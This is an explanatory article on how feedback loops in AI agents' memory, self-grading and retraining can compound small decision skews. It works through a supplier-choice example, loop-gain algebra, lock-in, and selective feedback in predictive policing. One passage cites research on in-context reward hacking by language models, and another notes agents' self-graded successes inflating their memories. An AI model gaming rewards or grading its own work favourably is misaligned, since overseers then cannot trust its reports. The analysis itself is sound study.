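# Feedback loops in autonomous decision systems: how small skews compound when agents log and learn from their own past decisions

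## How an agent comes to learn from its own decisions

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its later input. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating, the room warms up, and the thermostat responds to the higher temperature by turning the heating off. Automated decisions can form loops too. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on systems that decide on loans, college places and police patrols, and found that a loop can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

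AI agents also have feedback loops. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and often a memory that it keeps between tasks. Many agents record what they did and look it up when they get a similar task. This can keep them from repeating mistakes, but it also means that a small, unjustified preference in earlier decisions can become part of the evidence for later ones.

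### One task from start to finish

On its own, a language model only takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text, so a surrounding program has to carry out actions such as placing an order or opening a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls.

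Suppose a company's agent buys its office supplies. Two suppliers, Alder and Birch, sell the same printer paper at the same price, with equally reliable delivery. The catalogue lists suppliers alphabetically, so Alder always appears before Birch.

When an employee asks for forty boxes by Friday, the program searches the memory store before the model starts work. The memory store is the collection of episodes, notes and lessons that the agent keeps between tasks. Picking items from the store and adding them to the model's input is called retrieval. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, in which the program converts the new request and every stored request into lists of numbers, then fetches the past cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new request. The three agents tested in the paper fetched between one and four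 past cases per task.

After reading some old paper orders, the model writes a plan to check the catalogue, compare delivery dates and place the order. It calls the tools it needs and finds that both suppliers can deliver on Thursday. It picks Alder and sends the order. The order is confirmed and the price is within budget, so the agent marks the task a success. This mark is a self-grade, the agent's own judgment of whether its work was correct, made without access to the right answer. The agent then saves an episode, a record of one task that includes the steps taken and the result. It will probably retrieve this episode the next time someone requests paper.

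Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, put the same cycle into equations. At step *t* the agent has a goal *g* and a belief *b*ₜ about the state of its surroundings. It forms a plan, *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*), and turns the plan into an action, *a*ₜ = *E*(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ). It then observes the result, *o*ₜ₊₁, and updates its memory:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *L*(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

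The next belief depends on *m*ₜ₊₁, and the next action depends on that belief. So the agent's own action is an input to its later ones, along with whatever it observed.

### Two points too many

Suppose the agent picks Alder for 520 of 1,000 such orders, or 52%. The suppliers are equally good, so the evidence supports an even split. The agent has a skew, a systematic difference between what it chooses and what the evidence supports. Here the skew is 2 percentage points.

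None of those orders is a mistake on its own. When two suppliers are equal, the company loses nothing by choosing Alder. Splitting the orders evenly is a convention, but a sensible one, because a supplier's position in an alphabetical list has nothing to do with the paper it sells.

A two-point lean is small compared with what researchers have measured. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had language models recommend one of two products with matched ratings and specifications, while varying the price and the sales language. GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where the sales language had little influence. The order mattered mostly when the two products were nearly tied. For models that were highly sensitive to price, a markup of at most 3.2% cancelled the advantage of being listed first.

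Other models favor other positions. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI agents in a simulated market. When choosing among three identical businesses, the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third-listed contractor 66.7% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Asking an agent to behave differently may not help. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an instruction to ignore position made no statistically significant difference to the position effect in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well show less position bias.

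Because the catalogue in the example is alphabetical, a preference for a position becomes a preference for a company, and the episode records the company's name. If the catalogue shuffled its entries, the agent could favor whichever supplier came first and each supplier would still receive about half the orders. Buecheler and colleagues point out that even an agent that always picks the first option looks indifferent once the order is balanced.

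### Four routes back to the input

The decision for Alder can return to the agent by four routes, and a single agent may have all of them at once.

An agent learns from its own decisions most quickly through the text of the current task. The program running the agent adds everything the model writes, and every tool result, to the prompt for the next step. If the agent notes early on that Alder looks like the natural choice, it will read that note again when it compares delivery dates. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt. When the text grows too long, the program replaces it with a condensed version, which still derives partly from the model's own output.

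The memory store carries decisions from one task to the next. When somebody needs paper again, the model's input includes the record of last week's successful order from Alder.

Retraining works more slowly. The company might later train the model further on its purchasing logs, in which 52% of the paper orders went to Alder. This would adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. The process is a loop because the agent's decisions shaped the logs. Pagan and colleagues note that a system whose new training data do not depend on earlier decisions has a memory but no feedback loop of this type. Their examples of loops include hiring systems that learn about the skills of only the people hired. This is selective feedback, which means learning outcomes only for the options that were chosen.

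Finally, an agent's decisions can change the outside world, and the agent then learns from the result. With its extra orders, Alder hires a second driver and begins to deliver faster than Birch. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on this effect, called performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it describes. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, a lender charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it rates as risky, which makes default more likely. Language models can create this type of loop without any retraining because they write to web pages and run commands whose effects they later encounter, as *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) observes.

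This route is awkward to judge. Once Alder really is faster, choosing it is correct, even though it became faster partly by accident.

### What agents write down

Researchers describe agents' memory in terms borrowed from psychology. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates them with an agent that handles customers' returns. The agent's episodic memory holds individual cases. Its semantic memory holds general rules that it might form after hundreds of cases, for example that customers who receive damaged goods within seven days qualify for an express replacement. Its procedural memory holds scripts for processing a return, and its working memory is the text in the model's context window during a case. The survey describes the step from cases to rules as fragile and hard to validate.

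*Generative Agents*, an early and influential system, simulated a village of characters run by a language model. Each character had a stream of raw observations with timestamps. As *Generative Agents* (2023) sets out, retrieval ranked the observations by adding up three scores:

- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of game time since the last retrieval
- importance, which the model itself rates from 1 to 10 when it stores the observation
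- relevance, the similarity between the stored text and the present situation

Two or three times a game day, the model also wrote "reflections", more general conclusions with pointers to the observations behind them, and stored these in the same stream. Even the ranking contains small feedback loops. The model's own rating affects what it sees later, and because retrieval resets the recency clock, an item that has just been retrieved is more likely to be retrieved again.

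A different approach is to store advice. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an agent that makes an attempt, receives a score and then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. It keeps only the latest accounts, usually one to three. Each account is a lesson, meaning a general rule or piece of advice that the agent writes from one or more episodes. For factual questions, the score came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. For simulated household chores, it came from either a language model's judgement or a simple rule that triggered reflection if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 chores over a series of attempts.

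*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) relies even less on outside checks. A language model labeled each finished task a success or a failure without access to the right answer. The agent then drew lessons from both successes and failures, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself, and simply added them to the store. A wrong label or bad luck can produce a wrong lesson, but on balance the lessons helped. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.5% to 48.8%.

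Agents also store skills, which are reusable procedures that often include code. *SimSkill* (2026) describes a traffic simulation agent with separate folders for timestamped episodes, skills, and a knowledge base with one page per concept. Skills are compact and easy to reuse, but according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a procedure can lose the evidence that once justified it. A skill's usefulness also seems to depend on who writes it. On a benchmark cited in *SoK* (2026), curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points on average, while skills that agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

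Commercial agents in 2026 mostly keep their memories as ordinary text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved approaches, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find things. Note-taking is on by default in local sessions, and the start of the notes' index (up to 200 lines) loads with every new conversation. Session transcripts are deleted after a set period, but the notes stay until someone edits or deletes them, so a conclusion can remain after the record of how the agent reached it is gone.

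Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, its files contain summaries, durable entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence from earlier sessions. For companies that build their own agents, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can share, with a log of every change and a way to return to earlier versions. Another feature, "dreaming", reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for patterns and reorganizes the memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says dreaming can pick up "workflows that agents converge on". This is useful if the agents converged on a workflow because it is good, but the purchasing agents might have converged on Alder for other reasons.

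### How behavior changes while the model stays the same

All of these memory systems can work without changing the model's weights. Shinn and colleagues treat an agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, as the combination of the model's weights and the contents of its memory. A change to either can change the agent's behavior. In the ReasoningBank experiment, the same model produced both the 40.5% and the 48.8% results.

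The purchasing agent could therefore buy differently in December than in January, even if the company ran the same version of the model all year. Its store is empty in January, but by December it holds hundreds of orders for paper, somewhat more than half of them with Alder. Testing the model with an empty store would show only how the agent buys in January.

### Skew, random error and learning

An uneven split can occur without a skew. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so even a neutral agent would rarely send exactly half its orders to each supplier. Over 100 orders, its share for Alder would typically differ from 50% by about 5 points, so a result of 52% would not be evidence of a skew. Over 2,500 orders, the typical deviation shrinks to 1 point, and 52% starts to suggest a real preference. A skew consistently favors one supplier, so it doesn't average out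 over many orders as random errors in both directions tend to.

Chance events can have lasting effects on an agent once it has a memory. An agent with no preference between two suppliers has a 1 in 16 chance of placing its first five orders with the same one. If it then consults those orders and mistakes them for a policy, it will start to favor that supplier. When early choices determine later ones, even if the early ones were accidental, the result is called lock-in.

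A preference can also be justified. If Birch misses three of its next ten delivery dates while Alder misses none, the agent ought to send more orders to Alder, and a share of 70% or 80% might not be a skew. Whether it is depends on the evidence and where that evidence comes from. The ideal is ground truth, the correct answer or actual result, established independently of the agent. For a paper order, that might be the time the warehouse received the boxes. In practice, people often have to settle for the broader category of outside evidence, which is information about a decision's quality that does not come from the agent or a similar model, such as a test run, a document or a measured result. The agent's note that the order "succeeded" is neither ground truth nor outside evidence, because the agent wrote it itself, before the paper arrived.

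Drift is a lasting change in an agent's decisions that better evidence does not justify. If Alder's share climbs from 52% in January to 58% in June and stays there, while the two suppliers' delivery records remain equal, the agent has drifted by 6 percentage points. If the share had stayed at 52%, the agent would have a skew but no drift. Whether the agent drifts depends largely on the loop gain, which is how much skew each unit of skew in one round produces in the next.

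## When a skew merely repeats, when it settles and when it runs away

The purchasing agent's initial 2-point lean toward Alder could stay at 2 points for years, grow a little and stop, or grow until Birch gets no orders. The outcome is hard to guess. In their control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) explain that the parts of a loop influence each other, so reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular. The loop therefore has to be analyzed as a whole, and a little algebra helps.

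### The argument for compounding

The argument that a small skew will compound has four premises:

1. The agent's first choices lean one way.
2. Those choices leave a trace in the record.
3. The trace makes the agent likelier to choose the same way again.
4. Correction from outcomes is weaker than this reinforcement.

There is good evidence that agents' first choices are often skewed. Both list position and order of arrival can affect them. *Magentic Marketplace* found that AI buyers accepted the first offer to reach them 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never took the third. A company can shuffle its catalogue, or collect all the offers before the agent sees any, so that no supplier benefits consistently. A price difference can also outweigh position, but the difference needed varies by model. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first offset a markup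 of 14% for GPT-4o mini, and of more than 80% for two models that gave little weight to price.

An agent with a memory keeps traces of its past decisions by design, and they can be hard to remove. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a rule that Alder is the safest choice for paper, and follows it for a month. If someone then deletes the rule, a month of orders from Alder remains in the memory store, and the agent may derive the same rule from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They do not consider amplification inevitable, however, and an agent doesn't have to keep everything it writes. They built one that stores raw records, writes fresh advice for each task and then discards the advice. Using the model Llama-4-Scout, it completed 54.7% of a set of simulated household tasks, against 42.7% for a version that stored its advice.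 The raw records can still preserve an old skew.

The evidence that a trace influences the next choice is mixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Even very large models did worse, although they were almost perfect when the history was correct. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use models that reason in this way, so this result is a serious objection to the claim that a trace influences the next choice. The experiment measured whether errors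 led to more errors, which is not quite the same as whether a choice led to its own repetition.

Two 2026 papers come closer to that question. *From Inertia to Objectivity* describes research agents that stick to their own earlier queries, plans and conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested whether search agents would abandon a failing strategy. A Qwen model switched strategy every time when it had no history, 87% of the time with a neutral history, and only 23.5% of the time with a history of dead ends about as long as the neutral one. So most of the drop came from the history's content rather than its length. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed confirmation bias, a tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did not, so anyone running an agent would have to test the particular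 model.

How well outcomes correct a skew depends partly on how much the options differ. Alder and Birch are equally good, so an agent that favors Alder sees no late deliveries or high bills that would count against its choice. If Birch cut its prices by 20%, an agent that compares prices would probably notice. Correction therefore tends to be weakest where a wrong choice does the least harm, which is a fair reason to worry less about compounding. This is less reassuring when the agent never learns how the other option would have turned out.

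Experiments also suggest that drift can stop by itself. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues had models rewrite a passage over eight turns while new instructions conflicted with the original rules. In a second experiment, models played customers in shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, the researchers measured how far a model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The difference fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing throughout the conversation.

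### If the skew only repeats

Suppose the agent leans toward Alder but its past choices don't affect later ones. The skew stays at 2 points, so over 10,000 orders Alder gets about 5,200 instead of 5,000. This hardly matters for paper, but if the agent were screening 10,000 loan applications, the same skew could wrongly change the decision for about 200 people, even without feedback.

Small errors can also add up within a task that needs many correct steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that if each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls to about one half after 69 steps. People often call this compounding, but the error rate at each step stays constant, whereas in a feedback loop it changes.

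### The simplest model of a loop

A simple model of such a loop needs two numbers:

next skew = *d* + *g* × present skew

Here *d* is the new skew that enters each round, for example from the order of the catalogue, and *g* is the loop gain. A round can be a single order, a week of orders or the time between two retrainings, as long as it stays the same. *feedback controller*, a guide to temperature control, defines loop gain by how large a small disturbance is after it has travelled once around the loop.

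Suppose *d* is 2 percentage points and the agent starts with no skew. The skew then develops as follows, in percentage points:

| Loop gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 50 (ceiling) |

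With a gain of 0.5, half of the present skew returns in the next round and 2 fresh points join it. At a skew of 4 points, the loop returns 2 and the catalogue adds 2, so the skew stays at 4. In general, the skew stops changing when the next value equals the present one. Calling that value *s*:

*s* = *d* + *gs*

*s*(1 − *g*) = *d*

*s* = *d*/(1 − *g*)

With *d* = 2, this gives 4 points for a gain of 0.5 and 20 points for a gain of 0.9. Each round multiplies the distance from the settled value by *g*, so a loop with a gain of 0.9 takes between six and seven rounds to halve that distance. Early on, it can look much like a runaway loop. After five rounds, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 produce skews of 8.2 and 12.2 points, a difference that chance could easily hide if each round has only 100 orders.

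The formula also shows that the settled skew becomes more sensitive to changes in gain as the gain approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 moves the settled skew from 4 points to about 4.4, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the skew from 20 points to 40. Early radio engineers used this effect deliberately. Lee (2003) recounts in *Feedback Systems* that Edwin Armstrong published an explanation in 1915 of how to get more amplification from a weak vacuum tube by returning part of its output to its input. If the tube multiplies a signal by *a* and a fraction *f* of the output returns, the total amplification is *a*/(1 − *af*). A loop gain *af* of 0.9 therefore multiplies the tube's amplification by 10, and a loop gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100.

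In the agent's case, the gain combines reinforcement from the record with correction from outcomes. Suppose 2 points of skew enter each round and, for each point already present, memory returns 0.9 points and correction removes 0.4. The gain is 0.5 and the skew settles at 4 points. If correction removes 0.9, the gain is zero and the skew only repeats at 2 points. If all the premises of the argument for compounding are true, the gain is above zero and the skew ends up larger than 2 points. A runaway requires a gain of at least 1, which needs separate evidence. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for agents that grade their own work.

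The conversations that Dongre and colleagues studied fit the same algebra. They modeled the turn-to-turn change in *D*, the difference from the reference model, as *a* + *bD*, and estimated the settled level as −*a*/*b*. This is *d*/(1 − *g*) with *d* = *a* and *g* = 1 + *b*. Their estimates without reminders imply gains of about −0.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −0.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, far below 1. This is good evidence against a runaway in those conversations, but weaker evidence that something was actively pulling the models back, because the same method would give a gain near zero if the difference merely varied at random around a fixed average. Reminding the models of their goal lowered the estimated level for the 8B model from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for the 70B model rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

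### Ceilings, corrections and delays

With a gain of 1.1, the agent's skew passes 31 points after ten rounds and reaches 50 in the fourteenth. Alder then gets every order, so the skew can't grow any further, which engineers call saturation. Åström and Murray note that saturation usually accompanies positive feedback, in which an increase leads to a further increase. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a loud howl, but its volume is limited. Saturation can also affect a loop with a gain below 1. At a gain of 0.97 the formula gives about 67 points, which is above the maximum of 50, so this skew saturates too.

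The two kinds of loop respond differently when someone removes the original cause. If the company fixes its catalogue, so that *d* drops to zero, a 20-point skew with a gain of 0.9 shrinks to 18 points, then 16.2, and eventually disappears. With a gain of 1.1, an agent that already sends every order to Alder keeps doing so. If the company cut the skew to 5 points, the skew would grow again. To stop that growth, the company would have to lower the gain, for instance by limiting what the agent reads from its memory store.

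A loop can also shrink errors. In negative feedback, the system measures the gap between the actual and desired result and acts to reduce it. Åström and Murray give the example of a car's speed control. Whether the car weighs 1,000 or 3,000 kilograms, the controller brings it from 25 to 30 meters per second within about five seconds, because it responds to the measured speed and does not use the weight. In the purchasing example, a program could compare Alder's share with 50% each week and shift the agent's choices to counter any difference. If this made the overall gain −0.5, the skew would settle at 2/1.5, or about 1.3 points, less than the 2 points that enter each round.

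However, a late correction can make a skew worse. Suppose Alder has a 10-point advantage that would stay the same if nobody intervened, and a manager adjusts the agent each week to offset 80% of the reported skew. With current figures, the skew falls to 2 points after one week and 0.4 after two. If the figures are two weeks old, the same rule keeps correcting a skew that has already gone. The skew falls to 2, then −6, −14 and −15.6, where the minus sign means a preference for Birch. By the eighth week it has swung back to more than 21 points in Alder's favor.

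### When chance picks the winner

So far, the cause of the skew has always pushed toward Alder. If we run a hundred copies of such an agent, most will drift the same way. But under lock-in, identical systems can end up in different places by chance.

Suppose two copies of the agent have no built-in preference, but by luck one starts with a 3-point lean toward Alder and the other toward Birch. With a gain of 0.5, both leans fade to 1.5 points, then 0.75, and soon disappear. With a gain of 1.1, both leans grow, and after 30 more rounds one agent buys only from Alder and the other only from Birch.

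Economists have studied the same pattern in competing technologies. *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (2016) describes Brian Arthur's result for two equally good products. Small early events decide which one dominates if each adoption makes further adoptions more likely, but cancel out if it makes them less likely. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated Arthur's model with two types of buyer, who prefer different technologies but also value what earlier buyers chose. Once one technology is far enough ahead, both types choose it and its lead can only widen, which is called lock-in. With feedback half as strong, lock-in often failed to occur among 10,000 buyers, because weaker feedback requires a larger lead, which takes longer to arise by chance. Reinforcement can also produce a lasting split. In the Pólya urn, a simple model of reinforcement, the share settles at a level that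 varies randomly from run to run, as *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains.

A systematic push and chance can also act together. For a gain of 1.1, the formula *d*/(1 − *g*) gives a tipping point of −20 points. An agent with exactly that skew would stay there, but above it the skew keeps moving toward Alder, and below it toward Birch. A stronger loop makes the outcome depend more on early luck because it brings the tipping point closer to zero. With a gain of 1.5, the tipping point is only −4 points. In a first round of 100 orders, chance alone typically moves Alder's share by about 5 points, so an unlucky start could send the agent to Birch despite its built-in preference for Alder.

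This makes averages misleading. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents lock in to Alder and 400 to Birch. Alder's average share is 60%, which suggests a moderate 10-point skew, but no agent behaves that way. If the split were 500 to 500, the average would show no skew, although every agent had stopped considering one supplier. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a real case in agents' memory stores, where the overall average described only 8.2% of individual runs. Detecting lock-in requires starting several copies of an agent from the same state and checking where each one ends.

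### What the linear model leaves out

In practice, the gain can depend on how large the skew already is, although it is fixed in the model. Suppose the agent picks one order at random from the last round and copies it. If 52% of those orders went to Alder, the agent will choose Alder 52% of the time, a gain of exactly 1. Now suppose it retrieves three random orders and follows the majority. If Alder's share was *p*, its next share is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which turns 52% into 53% and increases the skew from 2 points to 3. The gain is about 1.5 near an even split, but it falls as the share approaches 100%, where there is little room left to grow. A small change in how the agent reads its memory can therefore make a loop enlarge a skew that it would otherwise have preserved.

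The gain can also change over time. A hundred new orders make up half of the store if it held 100 before, but only 1% if it held 9,900, so the same decisions may matter less as the store fills. A new retrieval method or a model upgrade could change the gain suddenly. *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (2026) raises a similar problem in economics. If a system's parameters depend on its own history, the question of whether a growth coefficient has passed 1 "has no stable answer". An agent's measured gain describes its model, memory and tasks at the time of measurement.

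A real agent has several feedback loops at once, some acting within seconds and others over months. A single gain can't describe them all, and a week-long test would miss the slower ones. The model also assumes that the right split stays at 50%, which would no longer be true if extra orders made Alder faster.

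## Learning only from the options that were chosen

When the purchasing agent orders paper from Alder, it can learn whether Alder delivers on time, but it never learns how Birch would have handled the same order. This is called selective feedback. A wrong estimate of the option the agent didn't choose can persist because the agent gets no evidence to correct it.

Many institutions face the same problem. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. Police officers mostly discover crimes in the places they patrol. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name, where a label is the known outcome of a case. One of its examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person.

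Selective feedback also makes it harder to test a decision system. A bank that checks its credit model against past loans is testing it only on people it approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which such tests systematically misstated a model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around this by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases include outcomes that the stricter judges never see. A company that gives all its orders to one agent cannot make this comparison.

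### An urn model of police patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed that selective feedback can mislead a system even if every observation is accurate. Their model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn stands for the police records, with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Each day has three steps:

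1. Draw a ball at random. Red sends the officer to A, and black to B.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. Return the ball to the urn. If the officer found a crime, add another ball of the same color.

The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

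If the two areas have equal crime rates, this is the Pólya urn again, but slower, because the officer finds nothing on many days. A's share of the patrols settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each color, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 50 of each, the final share typically lands within about 5 percentage points of an even split. The officer could patrol forever without learning that the areas are the same. The loop gain is exactly 1, as it was for the agent that copied one random order from the last round.

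Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. A has 10/21 of the crime, so it should get 47.6% of the patrols. If the officer starts by visiting both areas equally often, A will produce the correct 47.6% of new records. But these records reduce the visits to A, and once its share of visits falls to 47.6%, it produces only 45.2% of new records. The model counts the difference in crime twice, once in the crimes found per visit and again in the number of visits. A's share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all patrols go to B.

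Reaching that long-run outcome can take a very long time, however. Ignoring chance, the number of records from A grows in proportion to the number from B raised to the power 10/11. If each area starts with ten records, A still gets a quarter of the patrols when B has about 1.8 million recorded crimes. With rates this close, early luck would matter much more than the eventual runaway. In the paper's simulations, the patrols converged on the busier area over 1,000 days, but these simulations used larger differences in crime and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round, to imitate software that uses only recent data.

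### Adding reports from residents

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports are outside evidence, because they don't depend on where the model sent the patrol. Suppose they match the true crime rates and count for half of the total, with the officer's own discoveries making up the other half. If *x* is the share of patrols that go to A, the expected daily additions to the records are:

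A: 0.5 × 0.10*x* + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 + 0.05*x*

B: 0.5 × 0.11(1 − *x*) + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.11 − 0.055*x*

The share stops changing when A's part of the additions equals *x*:

(0.05 + 0.05*x*) / (0.16 − 0.005*x*) = *x*

*x*² − 22*x* + 10 = 0

*x* = 11 − √111 ≈ 0.464

So A gets 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. The same calculation with other weights gives:

| Weight of residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in A |
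|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a little outside evidence prevents a complete runaway, but getting the split of patrols close to correct takes much more. The error also grows with the difference between the areas. Ensign and colleagues estimated that the busier of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents should get 56.7% of the patrols. With equal weights, the formula gives it about 60%.

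All these figures are based on the assumption that residents report crimes equally reliably everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. If people in A distrust the police and rarely call them, adding residents' reports could introduce a new skew.

### Correcting for where the officer looked

The paper's remedy is to filter out some of the crimes the officer finds before they enter the records. The filter drops a larger share of the crimes found in areas the officer was more likely to visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, it drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B.

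Suppose the true crime rate is 10% in both areas. Over 1,000 days, the officer visits A 900 times and finds 90 crimes, then visits B 100 times and finds 10. Without a correction, A appears to have nine times as much crime. The filter keeps an average of 9 records from each area. If B's rate were 11%, the officer would find 11 crimes there and the filter would keep 9.9 on average, so the ratio of A's records to B's would be 10 to 11, matching the true rates.

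In general, the chance of adding a record for A is *x* × (A's crime rate) × (1 − *x*). For B it is (1 − *x*) × (B's crime rate) × *x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), which cancels out when we compare the areas, leaving only the crime rates. Residents' reports don't need this filter, because they don't depend on the patrols.

The filter wastes data, discarding 82 of 100 discoveries in the example with equal rates. A less wasteful version keeps every record but weights each one in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit, as survey researchers do when some people are more likely than others to be in the sample. Both versions need a reliable record of how likely each choice was, and neither works for an area that the officer never visits.

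Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crimes will occur. They changed only the program's input data. In 300 runs of one year each without the filter, the forecasts varied widely and did not settle at the correct rates. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

The purchasing agent could make the same mistake by counting successes without counting attempts. Suppose 48 of Alder's 50 orders succeeded, and all 9 of Birch's did. Birch has the better record so far, though nine orders are too few to prove much. If the agent counts only the successful orders in its memory store, it will rate Alder higher.

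### From models to real police forces

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, it mostly selected areas that were already overrepresented in the records. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

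In this first result, the algorithm passes on an existing skew. To study feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted places and elsewhere grew larger than it did without the extra crimes.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crimes and that people don't always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, because extra discoveries in targeted places would make even representative starting data unrepresentative. Lum is right about the mechanism, but the 20% figure is an assumption. The Oakland study and the urn are both models, and neither measured what happened to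 a real police force.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides some field evidence from a trial in Los Angeles. It analyzes arrests in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013, where officers were randomly assigned each day to receive a map from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, most of which come from the public. The urn model implies that such inputs should weaken the loop.

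The trial provides less evidence about how a skew accumulates. The maps alternated from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the shared crime records could have affected both. The comparison also can't show whether arrests were already biased under the analysts. Arrests in the targeted zones roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, which the researchers linked to the higher crime rate there. If the algorithm had learned from arrests, those arrests would have fed back into its predictions, and Brantingham and colleagues warn against assuming their result would hold in that case. Two of the three researchers had also helped write a 2015 report on the same trial, and several of that report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

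### The hot stove effect

The officer in the urn example records only successes, but selective feedback can also mislead someone who keeps careful averages. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one form of this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove will never again sit on any stove, even a cold one.

The effect arises because people and programs return to options that seem good and avoid those that seem bad. Trying an overestimated option again reveals the mistake, but they don't retry an option they underestimate, so that mistake remains.

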